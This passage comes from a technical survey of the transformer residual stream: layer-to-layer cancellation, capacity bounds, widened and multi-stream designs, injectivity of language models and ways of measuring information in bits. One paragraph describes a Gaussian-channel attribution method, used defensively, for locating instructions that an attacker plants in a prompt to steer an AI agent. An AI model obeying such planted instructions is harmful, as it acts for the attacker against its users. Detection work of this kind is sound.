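The experiments show that later layers make artificial vectors behave more like real ones. Error correction restores the original signal, but an artificial vector has no original. The language experiment even depends on the model not undoing the change. A channel decoder also fails to recover the original when noise pushes a signal too close to another valid one, so the comparison with decoding still holds. But the evidence that models recover a particular damaged signal comes mainly from their tolerance of small disturbances.

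Layers also counteract one another when nobody has disturbed the stream. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the writes of neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This opposition appeared only later in training. When the researchers doubled a layer's write, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer cancelled the write almost completely along some directions and increased it by about half along others.

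Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer proposes several interpretations of a token and the next rejects the wrong ones, but they did not test this directly. Either way, the next layer removes the model's own output, not outside noise. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models are the two exceptions to this pattern, and Patrawala and colleagues suspect that dropout is the reason. Dropout makes exact cancellation difficult. If a layer writes the exact opposite of an earlier signal and dropout removes 10% of the coordinates, the remainder is about a third as long as the original signal. So training noise may discourage this form of error correction, even though it encourages error correction in Marshall and Kirchner's account.

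## How much the residual stream can carry

Interference limits how many signals can share the residual stream, but the size of the limit depends on what one counts. Researchers use "bandwidth" for at least three quantities:

- **Dimensions**, such as the 768 of GPT-2 small.
- **Features that components can read back**, which can far outnumber the dimensions if few are active at once.
- **Relations or functions that a layer can compute**, a number that depends on the layer's weights as well as on the stream.

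None of these is a number of bits, and one of them can be scarce while the others are plentiful.

### A hundred neurons per dimension

Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2021 that the residual stream's bandwidth would be in very high demand. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the 25 MLP layers that have written to the stream therefore contain 100 neurons per dimension, and the 25 that will read from it contain another 100. The embedding and unembedding matrices mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions, but the remaining dimensions are still far too few for each neuron to have its own.

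By this argument, neurons have to share directions, but the stream may not be full, because an inactive neuron adds nothing to it. If 1% of the neurons were active at a token, the stream at the midpoint would contain about one active write per dimension. Even that would be enough for a simple projection to pick up as much interference as signal, if the writes were equally strong and in random directions.

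If the residual stream has little spare room, a model should benefit from deleting information that no later component needs. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such "memory management". Some neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read, and some attention heads mostly attend to their own position and write back the negative of what they read there. If a neuron reads a value of 3 along some direction and writes −3 along it, it removes the signal and frees the direction. But the usual activation functions return almost nothing for negative inputs, so the same neuron would leave a value of −3 almost unchanged. Elhage and colleagues noted that these components may delete information only in certain cases.

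Later measurements show a lot of cancellation, but little of it looks like memory management, where the model deletes old information to free space. Patrawala and colleagues observed neighbouring layers opposing each other, but in that case the cancelled signal is only one layer old. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small corrects predictions, and the growth of the stream in GPT-2 XL may mean that new signals outweigh old ones instead of erasing them. Good evidence of memory management would show that later components reuse a direction after it has been cleared, and that they perform worse when the deletion is blocked.

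### Few channels, or many that point the same way?

The stream varies much more along some directions than others, so its covariance matrix has a few very large eigenvalues. In online discussions, researchers have disagreed about what this means in networks the size of GPT-2. One view is that signals that vary together carry the same information, so there are only a few channels. The other is that all the channels are available, but the writes tend to point in similar directions.

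The small eigenvalues of the covariance matrix matter more than the large ones for how much the residual stream can carry. Suppose 100 components write independent signals of variance 1, and any two of their write directions have a cosine of 0.25. The covariance matrix then has one eigenvalue of 25.75 and 99 of 0.75. Although one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, a later component could still recover any of the signals exactly, because the 100 directions are linearly independent. If all 100 components wrote the same signal instead, the matrix would still have one large eigenvalue, but the others would be zero.

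A more direct test is to change the stream slightly at the first layer and see how it changes at the last layer. One participant in the dispute calculated this for a single text. Many directions of change had almost no effect, but many others had an effect not much smaller than the largest. This suggests that many channels are open, though far from all of them. The dispute was about networks at the start of training, so it bears more on what the architecture allows than on what a trained model uses.

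### How many relations attention can look up

A model also has to compute with what it reads. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asked how many relations between items one attention layer can store. The layer must learn a fixed list of $m'$ relations among $m$ items, such as "France" to "Paris", and then pick out the related pairs from any selection of the items given as context. Adler considers only the QK circuits, which determine where heads attend, and measures their size by the total key dimension $D_K$, the number of heads times the key dimension of each head. In each layer of GPT-2 small, $D_K$ is 12 × 64 = 768.

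A counting argument gives a lower bound. The query and key matrices contain $2\,d_{\text{model}}D_K$ numbers, where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of the stream. If each number has $b$ useful bits, there are at most $2^{2b\,d_{\text{model}}D_K}$ different settings (ignoring one extra number, a threshold), and every list of relations needs a different one. Therefore

$$2b\,d_{\text{model}}D_K\;\ge\;\log_2\binom{m(m-1)}{m'}.$$

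The total key dimension therefore has to grow at least in proportion to $m'/d_{\text{model}}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. For example, specifying 50,000 relations among 50,000 tokens takes about 850,000 bits. In GPT-2 small, each unit of key dimension comes with 1,536 weights. At one useful bit per weight, a layer would need a total key dimension of at least 555, which is less than the 768 it has. Adler proves the same bound without counting bits, assuming that related and unrelated pairs have clearly different scores and that the weights and embeddings are limited in size.

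A wider stream matters here because it gives each key dimension more weights. The theorem is therefore about how much a layer can store in its weights, not how much can pass through a channel in use, which is what Shannon's capacity measures.

Adler also constructs weights that nearly reach the bound. Each item gets a random signature of $d_k$ entries, each 1 or −1, where $d_k$ is the key dimension of one head. An item's query is the signature of its partner, so the right pair scores $d_k$ while wrong pairs score around $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the stream has a separate dimension for each item, one head with $d_k$ of order $\log m$ is enough.

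With more items than dimensions, the head can only approximately identify the item from the stream, and the errors add noise of order

$$\frac{B}{d_{\text{model}}}\sqrt{d_k\log m},$$

where $B$ is the number of targets the head handles. The noise has to stay well below $d_k$, so $d_k$ must be at least of order $(B/d_{\text{model}})^2\log m$. A single head that handles all $m$ items needs a total key dimension of order $(m/d_{\text{model}})^2\log m$. If $m/d_{\text{model}}$ heads share the work, they need only $(m/d_{\text{model}})\log m$ between them. For 6,144 items in 768 dimensions, eight heads would need roughly an eighth of the total key dimension that one head needs.

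Using several heads helps even though each item has only one partner to attend to. Adler proves this advantage only for this type of construction, and a cleverer single head might do better. The main analysis also takes the highest score from any head, whereas real attention uses softmax. The softmax version requires another factor of $\log m$.

To test the theory, Adler trained query and key matrices on up to 512 items in 16 to 64 dimensions and looked for the smallest total key dimension that gave nearly perfect results. This minimum closely followed $1.19\,m\log m/d_{\text{model}}$, with $R^2=0.944$. The successful heads were small, with 5 to 24 dimensions each.

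A more realistic experiment used one complete transformer layer and fixed GPT-2 embeddings for 6,144 common tokens. The model had to learn a partner for every token, find that partner among 16 pairs in the context, and return the other member of the pair. With several heads and a total key dimension of 512, accuracy came close to 100%. With one head and a key dimension of 256 or more, some runs got almost nothing right and the others levelled off at about 81%. The failed runs suggest that a single large head is also hard to train, so the experiment doesn't measure capacity alone.

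### Computing with features in superposition

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied how many logical functions an MLP layer can compute. They assume $m$ features that are either 0 or 1, with at most $s$ of them active at once. A feature $f_k$ counts as readable if some direction $r_k$ satisfies

$$|r_k\cdot x-f_k|<\varepsilon$$

on every input. This is stricter than the usual requirement that some cutoff separates present from absent. Readings of 0.51 for present and 0.49 for absent would pass the usual test, but Hänni and colleagues prove that later layers may be unable to combine features with such small gaps.

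Their main task is to compute the AND of every pair of features, which is 1 when both are active. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, or about 500,000 neurons for 1,000 features. Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of features and makes it compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k\in\text{subset}}f_k-1\Big).$$

The neuron stays at zero unless at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, one averages all the neurons connected to both. If features 1 and 5 are active instead, a few of these neurons respond because they are also connected to 5, but most don't, so the average stays near zero.

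The number of neurons this requires grows only as a power of $\log m$. If the features are themselves in superposition, the required width is of order $\sqrt m$ according to the paper's theorem and $m^{2/3}$ according to its abstract, ignoring logarithms. With extra error-correcting layers, a deep network of width $d$ can imitate a logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$, which would be about 21,000 for $d=768$.

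These numbers are only a rough guide because the omitted factors can be enormous. The proof for features that are not in superposition uses on the order of $(\log m)^8/\varepsilon^2$ neurons. With natural logarithms, $\varepsilon = 1$ and no other constants, this is more than one neuron per pair of features until there are about 10,000 features. Better constructions may exist, but this one guarantees nothing useful for small models. The results also cover only fully connected networks with binary features, not transformers.

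Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all these ANDs readable. Being able to read the AND of two features from a trained network therefore doesn't show that training put it there.

### Long texts and the memory of a transformer

In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) derived a capacity bound that does use mutual information. They used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate how much the first half of a text reveals about the second. For books and Wikipedia articles, this quantity grew roughly as $L^\beta$, where $L$ is the text's length, over thousands of tokens.

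A model that has read the first half must carry this information forward in whatever it stores about the past, which Chen and colleagues call its history state $z$. Processing can't create information about the first half that the state doesn't contain, and a state made of finitely many numbers of limited precision can hold only so many bits. The mutual information that the model can capture is therefore at most

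$$C\cdot\dim(z)+\log M,$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the precision and $M$ is the size of the vocabulary. To keep up with longer texts, the state has to grow at least as fast as $L^\beta$.

In a transformer, the history state consists of the keys and values at all earlier positions. GPT-2 small stores 18,432 of these numbers per token, or about 18 million after 1,000 tokens, whereas the residual stream at the current position has 768. The history state grows with every token, so the transformer meets the condition automatically. Each position can read from this state, so a longer text doesn't by itself require a wider residual stream.

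The condition is harder to meet for models such as Mamba, which compress the past into a state of fixed size. When Chen and colleagues tested models on books, GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and Mamba with 130 million did about equally well early in a 4,096-token sequence, but GPT-2 did better later on. A 355-million-parameter GPT-2 started out behind a Mamba model more than twice its size and caught up. A model that fails the condition will necessarily miss some information, though meeting it isn't enough to make a model good at using long texts.

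### Narrowing and dividing the stream

Changing the residual stream is one way to test whether it is short of room. In an informal experiment, small transformers learned to predict sequences from processes with hidden states. The experimenter added a coin flip that affected the predictions for a while and then became irrelevant. The result remained in the stream long after that. Removing it this late made no difference, although removing it earlier had raised the loss.

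Narrowing the stream did not by itself remove the outdated information, but when there were several old coin flips, narrower models dropped the oldest first. This is consistent with models storing useless information until they run out of room. However, attention has to fetch the old result again at every new position, so a narrow model may stop fetching it without ever deleting anything.

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) divides the residual stream in two to make small language models easier to interpret. Attention writes only to a "token stream", and MLP layers write only to a "context stream". Attention weights are computed from the sum of both streams, but the information that heads move between positions comes only from the token stream. After brief training, an undivided model had a loss of 2.58 and the divided one 2.67. When the token stream kept the original embeddings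 throughout and attention wrote elsewhere, the loss was 2.66. These models could therefore move only raw token embeddings between positions and still have a loss just 3% or so higher than the undivided model's.

They also restricted how much the channels belonging to different heads could mix:

| Mixing between heads' channels | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | – |
| One number per pair of heads, in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% |
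| None in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| None in attention or MLP layers | 2.62 | 7.9% |

An increase of 0.20 raises perplexity by 22%, so complete separation makes the model's predictions substantially worse. But with six heads, a matrix that keeps the heads apart has only a sixth of the usual number of weights, so some of the increase may come from the smaller model rather than from less communication. The models had fewer than 30 million parameters and were trained on school materials, so larger models trained on varied text may respond differently.

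### Widening the stream

Simply widening an ordinary transformer's stream is a poor test of capacity, because every matrix connected to it grows too. Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, avoided this by replacing the vector at each position with a matrix. A component stores a vector $x$ by adding $q\,x^{\top}$ to the matrix, where $q$ is a learned key. A later component with key $r$ then reads

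$$r^{\top}\Big(\sum_p q_p x_p^{\top}\Big)=\sum_p (r\cdot q_p)\,x_p^{\top}.$$

When a residual stream stores vectors under keys, a component reading from it receives only the vectors whose keys overlap with its own. Nearly perpendicular keys therefore keep interference low, as nearly perpendicular directions do in an ordinary stream. Doubling the size of the keyed stream lengthens the keys but leaves the large matrices unchanged. For a model with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium, this adds less than 1% to the parameters and the computation, whereas doubling the stream in an ordinary transformer adds 100% to the parameters and about 94% to the computation.

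With streams 2.5 to 4 times as large as usual, the new models needed fewer resources to match the loss of the largest ordinary transformer in the study:

| Needed to reach a loss of 3.03 | Transformer | Matrix version |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 million | 305 million |
| Training tokens | 6.04 billion | 3.55 billion |
| Computation (operations) | 1.18 × 10¹⁹ | 4.97 × 10¹⁸ |
| Training time | – | 4% longer |

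The savings in computation did not make training faster. The comparison also changes more than capacity, because most of the new read and write operations keep signals and gradients closer to a constant size at the start of training. But Mak and Flanigan also enlarged the stream without changing the model's size or computation per example, and performance improved, which is the most direct evidence here that extra capacity helps.

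Hyper-connections, the parallel copies of the residual stream used in DeepSeek-V4, widen it in a different way. DeepSeek's version, from *mHC* (2025), requires the matrix that mixes the streams to have non-negative entries, with every row and column adding up to one, so that repeated mixing can't amplify signals. The layers do no more computation, but more data has to move in and out of memory. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another model with four streams.

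In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. Its four streams of 4,096 dimensions hold 16,384 numbers per token, but they are blended into 4,096 numbers before each layer receives them. The researchers measured how many streams a layer uses by calculating $1/\sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the share of the reading or writing weight that goes to stream $j$. By this measure, layers read from an average of 2.0 streams and wrote to an average of 1.8.

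This doesn't mean that two streams would be enough. A layer that puts 70% of its weight on one stream and 10% on each of the others has an effective count of 1.9, but it still uses all four. Different streams also dominated at different depths. To find out what the model needed, Zhao and colleagues changed it without retraining:

| Change | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Keep each layer's three largest reading or writing weights | at most 2.7% |
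| Keep only the two largest | 12–14% |
| Stop mixing between streams in the last 21 layers | 1.9% |
| Stop mixing in the first 22 layers | **41%** |
| Use constant average mixing in the first 22 layers | 0.2% |

A model trained with fewer streams from the start might adapt and lose less. The last two rows show that the early layers need to exchange information between streams, but hardly need to adjust the exchange to the text. The streams weren't copies of one another, since their average cosine similarity was about 0.4 after the first layer.

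Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that models with 120 and 360 million parameters used much less of the extra capacity. Signals and interpretable features were concentrated in one dominant stream, so the models behaved more like single-stream models. In another model, Peng and colleagues removed streams and partly restored them, and found that some pairs were redundant while others complemented each other. Widening the stream therefore adds capacity that a trained model may not use.

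### Making earlier outputs addressable

Attention residuals, which Kimi Team introduced in 2026, go further by keeping earlier outputs separate. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, the input to layer $l$ is

$$a_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i,$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding and each later $v_i$ is the output of an earlier layer. The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ add up to one. They come from a softmax over the match between a learned query for layer $l$ and each normalised output, so they can change with the text.

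If all the weights were equal, $a_l$ would be the ordinary stream divided by the number of outputs, and the normalisation before the layer would undo the division. The method therefore makes a difference only when the weights are unequal. A layer can then bring back a faint early signal without it being written again. The weights are more concentrated when the sources are individual outputs rather than running totals. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that the largest weight in deep layers was about 0.6 with individual outputs but only about 0.2 with running totals, because neighbouring totals are nearly the same.

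The drawback is that the model has to keep all those outputs in memory. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a simple implementation saves three times as many activations during training. Large models therefore usually add up the outputs of several layers and choose among these sums.

*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* compares the main designs at 18 billion parameters, including its own, which makes four separate selections from the earlier outputs:

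| Design | Training loss | Average benchmark score | Compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stream | 1.799 | 37.5 | 1.00 |
| Four parallel streams (mHC) | 1.776 | 41.7 | 1.30 |
| Attention residuals | 1.769 | 41.8 | 1.35 |
| Multi-stream attention residuals | **1.750** | **45.7** | **1.58** |

The last column shows how many times as much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, averaged over four model sizes. The best-performing design stores only one stream and creates the others when needed by mixing in outputs from nearby tokens. In a smaller model, removing this mixing raised the loss from 1.847 to 1.862, close to the 1.867 of plain attention residuals. Much of the design's advantage therefore comes from a new way to move information between tokens, not from extra capacity in the stream.

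Selecting an output takes few dimensions. In *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, Su (2026) calculated the selection weights from only 128 of a stream's 1,024 dimensions, while still passing on the outputs in full. The loss fell from 2.973 to 2.944, averaged over three runs. Kimi K3, which uses attention residuals, chooses among at most nine sources at a time with 7,168-dimensional queries, but Su estimated that these queries effectively use about 600 dimensions.

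Researchers disagree about whether different parts of a vector should come from different layers. According to *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, splitting the vector this way made the original design worse. But Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, split it into eight parts and got a lower loss at all three model sizes they tried, although in the largest model the loss fell only from 2.759 to 2.754. Splitting it into 16 parts raised the loss to 2.825. Even with custom code, training ran at 55 to 88% of an ordinary transformer's speed.

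### More room or easier training?

A lower loss could mean that the old stream was too small, or that the new one is easier to train. Alimaskina and colleagues made the streams differ at the start of training, which made one stream less dominant and improved performance. The number of streams stayed the same, so this gain came from better training. Increasing the number of selections in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* from four to eight lowered the loss by only 0.001, which also suggests that adding capacity soon stops helping.

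Parallel streams and attention residuals seem to solve much the same problem. In a model with 10 billion parameters, parallel streams lowered the loss by 0.027 and attention residuals lowered it by 0.031. Together they lowered it by 0.037, well below the 0.058 expected if the gains were independent. Parallel streams add room for information, and attention residuals keep the outputs of earlier layers from fading, but either change may also make it easier for gradients to reach early layers.

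If a shortage of dimensions were the problem, extra streams should help most in models with many neurons per dimension. Luo and colleagues trained models with 36, 96 and 144 neurons per dimension, counted across all layers, and hyper-connections lowered their losses by 0.032, 0.066 and 0.086, as the 2021 argument predicts. But the models with more neurons per dimension are also deeper, with 12, 24 and 36 layers. Deeper models are harder to train and let early signals fade more, so hyper-connections may have helped them more by easing those problems. Comparing models of equal depth but different MLP widths would separate the two explanations.

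## Measuring information in bits

Mutual information is a natural candidate for measuring how much information the residual stream carries, because it is expressed in bits and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. But in an ordinary transformer, its value is nearly the same at every layer.

Let $X$ be the prompt and $T$ the vector at its last position after some layer. Their mutual information is $I(X;T)=H(X)-H(X\mid T)$. Without noise, the vector determines the prompt unless another prompt produces exactly the same vector. If no two prompts share a vector, $H(X\mid T)$ is zero and $I(X;T)$ equals the entropy of the prompt, $H(X)$, which doesn't depend on the layer or the model's weights.

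With 32-bit numbers, the residual stream vector at one position of GPT-2 small has enough capacity to distinguish every possible prompt. Its 768 numbers can store 24,576 bits. A prompt of 128 random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary has an entropy of 128 × 15.6, or about 2,000 bits, which is a twelfth of that capacity. A prompt of 1,024 random tokens, the most GPT-2 accepts, has about 16,000 bits. With 16-bit numbers, the vector could store only 12,288 bits, so some 1,024-token prompts would have to share a vector.

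### Different prompts give different vectors

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only transformers are almost always injective, meaning that they never give two different prompts the same vector. Having enough room for distinct vectors doesn't guarantee this by itself.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final vectors as a function of the model's parameters. Softmax, layer normalisation and smooth activation functions such as GELU are all real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point, so the distance is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. For example, $x^2-y^2$ is zero only on two lines in the plane. Parameters drawn from a continuous distribution have probability zero of landing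 in such a set.

The remaining step is to find one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts. If they differ at an early token, one can set an attention head to attend almost entirely to that token and copy it to the last position. The result still holds after training, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or fold parameter space but can't map a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero.

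The theorem assumes exact real numbers and training by gradient descent, whereas computers round and most language models train with Adam. It also allows for deliberate exceptions, such as giving two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in real models. They compared the last vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model or layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, compared more than 343 billion pairs, and again found no collisions.

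They also recovered prompts from the vectors. Their algorithm tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the vector there, then moves on to the next position. On GPT-2 small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the vectors at every position in a layer. The last vector alone identifies the prompt in principle, but they give no efficient way to recover the prompt from it.

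*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to a model's output. By this measure, the next-token probabilities contain all the information in the prompt, regardless of its length.

### The dispute over compression

Researchers had already run into this problem in simpler networks. According to the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, a good network keeps the information in its input that helps predict the answer and discards the rest. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that training has two phases, in which hidden layers first gain information about both the input and the answer, and then lose information about the input. They suggested that this compression explains why networks do well on new data.

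To get finite numbers, they sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, the journal version of a 2018 conference paper, showed how the bins could produce the second phase. Consider a neuron that computes $\tanh(wx)$ for four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3:

| Weight $w$ | Outputs | Bins in use | Estimated information |
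|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±0.01, ±0.03 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | ±0.46, ±0.91 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 3 | ±0.995, almost ±1 | 2 | 1 bit |

The four outputs are always different, so the true information is 2 bits in every row. As the weight grows during training, the estimate rises and then falls, even though no information is lost in the neuron.

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the compression phase with tanh, which flattens out at both ends, but it disappeared with ReLU, which is flat only on one side. Compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to do well on new data. It appeared just as strongly when each training step used all the data, although the original theory attributed it to the randomness of training on small batches. When some of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers did lose information about that part, as the theory predicted, but they lost it while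 learning the relevant part rather than in a later phase.

*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that compression also appears without saturating functions like tanh if the estimator adapts to the range of a layer's activity. But it acknowledges that the true mutual information in these networks is infinite because the input varies continuously.

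Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explained that the binned estimates had been measuring real clustering. They repeated the 2017 experiment with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves flattened out at 12 bits, the entropy of the 4,096 inputs. With larger bins, the estimate falls when the network moves inputs of the same class closer together, even though no information is lost.

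They also added Gaussian noise to every hidden layer, both during and after training, which makes the mutual information finite and meaningful. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a network that recognises handwritten digits made 51 errors instead of 50, but at 0.5 it made 2,200. In these noisy networks, the information about the input did sometimes fall during training, when clusters tightened.

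The number of samples needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For one small network, the theoretical requirement was four billion samples, but the actual estimate used four million. A direct estimate in 768 dimensions is infeasible.

The dispute has since reached language models. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that a model with seven billion parameters went through both phases in pre-training, while a smaller one never approached the theoretical optimum. If these models are injective, the information about the input can't actually have fallen, and the curves probably show clustering here too. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) describes many earlier studies as unreliable even on whether a compression phase exists. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that residual connections tend to prevent compression, which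 makes sense because components add to the stream without overwriting it.

### Information that a component can use

One way out is to count only the information that a particular kind of reader could extract. This quantity is called $\mathcal V$-information, where $\mathcal V$ is the set of readers allowed:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to A)=H_{\mathcal V}(A)-H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid R),\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid R)=\inf_{q\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 q(a\mid r)\big].$$

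$R$ is the vector and $A$ is a property of the text. $H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid R)$ is the average loss of the best reader in the set $\mathcal V$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(A)$ is the best average loss without the vector as input. If $\mathcal V$ includes every possible reader, the difference $H_{\mathcal V}(A) - H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid R)$ is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose the stream contains two random bits along two directions, and $A$ is 1 when the bits differ. The vector determines $A$, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. But a linear reader can do no better than guess $A$, so its usable information is zero. If a neuron writes a third number that is 1 only when both bits are 1, a linear reader can add the first two numbers and subtract twice the third to get $A$ exactly, which raises the usable information to 1 bit. Processing the vector can never raise its mutual information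 with $A$, so mutual information doesn't measure whether a layer has made $A$ easier to read.

We must still choose which readers to allow. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, proposed using readers with the same form as the component that receives the vector. They tested how much grammatical information an attention head could extract. Their reader had the query and key matrices of a normal head, trained for this task. A syntax tree links each word to the word it depends on. To calculate the probability of each possible tree, they multiplied the attention weights along its links and divided the product by the sum of the products for all trees.

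They estimated that an English sentence has 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree, and that this number is the same at every layer. The usable part varied and was largest in the middle layers:

| Model | Best layer | Usable information | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 82% |

A head could not extract most of the syntax from an untrained copy of BERT, so training must have put it in a form that a head can use. But Pimentel and colleagues found that none of BERT's own heads had attention weights that looked much like syntax trees. The 28 bits therefore measure what a head could extract if it were trained to. No single head in BERT does this, though several might extract them together.

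The result depends on the set of readers. When Pimentel and colleagues made the query and key matrices identical, the best result was 23 bits. The choice of readers is less arbitrary than it sounds, because a transformer's architecture determines how each component reads the stream. Choosing which property to measure is harder, because each property has its own number of usable bits, and these numbers don't add up to a total for the stream.

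### Replacing vectors with codes

Another approach is to replace each vector with a simpler code and measure the information in the code. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, trained a network to turn each vector into a string of zeros and ones, four for each dimension, and to rebuild the vector from it. The training penalised errors in the rebuilt vector, the entropy of the bits, and correlations between bits. The total entropy of the bits is then an estimate of the information in the vectors.

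The method gave the right answer on artificial data built from a known number of independent on-off directions, but its estimates were too high without the penalties. Cho and colleagues then applied it to Llama 3.2-1B, using the vectors at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 in 262,144 texts. They trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and position. In each layer, the entropy grew with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. It levelled off later and at a higher value in deeper layers.

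Cho and colleagues cite Elhage and colleagues' description of the stream as a channel, and interpret the plateau as a fixed bandwidth for each layer. They suggest that once a layer reaches it, the model discards or distorts further information about the text. But if the model is injective, its vectors still distinguish every text, so nothing has been discarded outright. The plateau is in the variation large enough for the autoencoder to reproduce. Details of the earlier text may survive only as differences too small for the autoencoder to reproduce, and perhaps too small for the model's own components to use.

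They also found that the entropy at the last position fell when they gave the model more solved examples of a sentiment task, even though the prompts were longer. They conclude that learning from examples works by removing irrelevant information. The same distinction matters here, because the vectors may only have become more alike, as in Goldfeld and colleagues' clusters.

The number of bits also depends on assumptions. A sample of 262,144 texts can yield at most 262,144 different vectors, which corresponds to 18 bits. A higher estimate requires adding the entropies of the separate bits as if they were independent. The correlation penalty helps, but it doesn't guarantee independence. In the earlier example, the two random bits and the bit that indicates whether they differ are uncorrelated in pairs. Adding their entropies gives 3 bits, but the true total is 2 because any two of them determine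 the third. The width of the code, the strength of the penalties and the error accepted in the rebuilt vectors also affect the result.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues used much coarser codes to study how far ahead models plan in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025). They trained a network to summarise a block of vectors, from several layers and positions, as a single entry in a learned codebook. They then counted how often pairs of entries occur together to calculate the mutual information between two blocks, such as the vectors before an answer and those computed while the model produces it.

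They warn against taking the absolute values seriously. With 256 entries, for example, the result could never exceed 8 bits, however much the two blocks had in common. They therefore divided every value by the largest in the same analysis and compared only these ratios. Before answering, models kept information about distant tokens when the task required it, but mostly about the next token when the task was local. The models also kept information about correct answers that they didn't give. Such comparisons are informative, but they don't measure how much the stream can carry.

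### Assuming Gaussian noise

One can also keep the vectors as they are and calculate how much information would get through if there were noise. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, did this for the path from part of a prompt to the model's next token. They imagine adding a small random change to the embeddings of that part, with variance $\tau$ in each dimension, and ask how much the next token would reveal about the change. An exact calculation is impractical, so they replace the model with a linear channel with Gaussian noise that responds to small changes in the same way. The information through that channel is

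$$\tfrac12\log_2\det(I+\tau M)=\tfrac12\sum_i\log_2(1+\tau\lambda_i).$$

The matrix $M$ describes how strongly each small change in the embeddings shifts the next-token probabilities, and $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. Each term is Shannon's formula for a Gaussian channel, with $\tau\lambda_i$ as the signal-to-noise ratio.

The scale $\tau$ isn't a property of the model. If $M$ has a single eigenvalue of 3, the formula gives 0.19 bits for $\tau=0.1$, 1 bit for $\tau=1$ and 2 bits for $\tau=5$. Štorek and colleagues proved that the formula doesn't underestimate the true information as $\tau$ approaches zero. For large $\tau$, it can greatly overestimate the information, because its value grows without limit while a single token from GPT-2's vocabulary can't reveal more than 15.6 bits.

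This matters little for the method's purpose, which is to find the parts of a prompt that influence an AI agent's actions, such as instructions planted by an attacker. The method ranks the parts by the sum of the eigenvalues, which doesn't involve $\tau$. But it treats everything between the prompt and the output as the channel, so it doesn't measure how much information passes through the residual stream at any one layer.

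Some researchers use the word "information" for quantities that involve no message at all. Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, define the information in a set of vectors partly by its effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the matrix of vectors divided by the sum of all of them. Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10. In 15 models that process images and text, they found that attention mostly rearranges vectors within the directions already in use, while MLP layers add new ones. The formula looks like an entropy, but it measures how evenly the vectors spread over different directions. Stretching the stream along one axis changes the effective rank and leaves the mutual information the same.

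### A transformer with real noise

The most direct solution is to make the channel noisy. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, did this in small vision transformers. These models divide an image into patches and keep a residual stream for each patch, as a language model does for each token. Information can move between patches only through attention, so Murphy added noise to everything attention writes and left the rest of the network unchanged.

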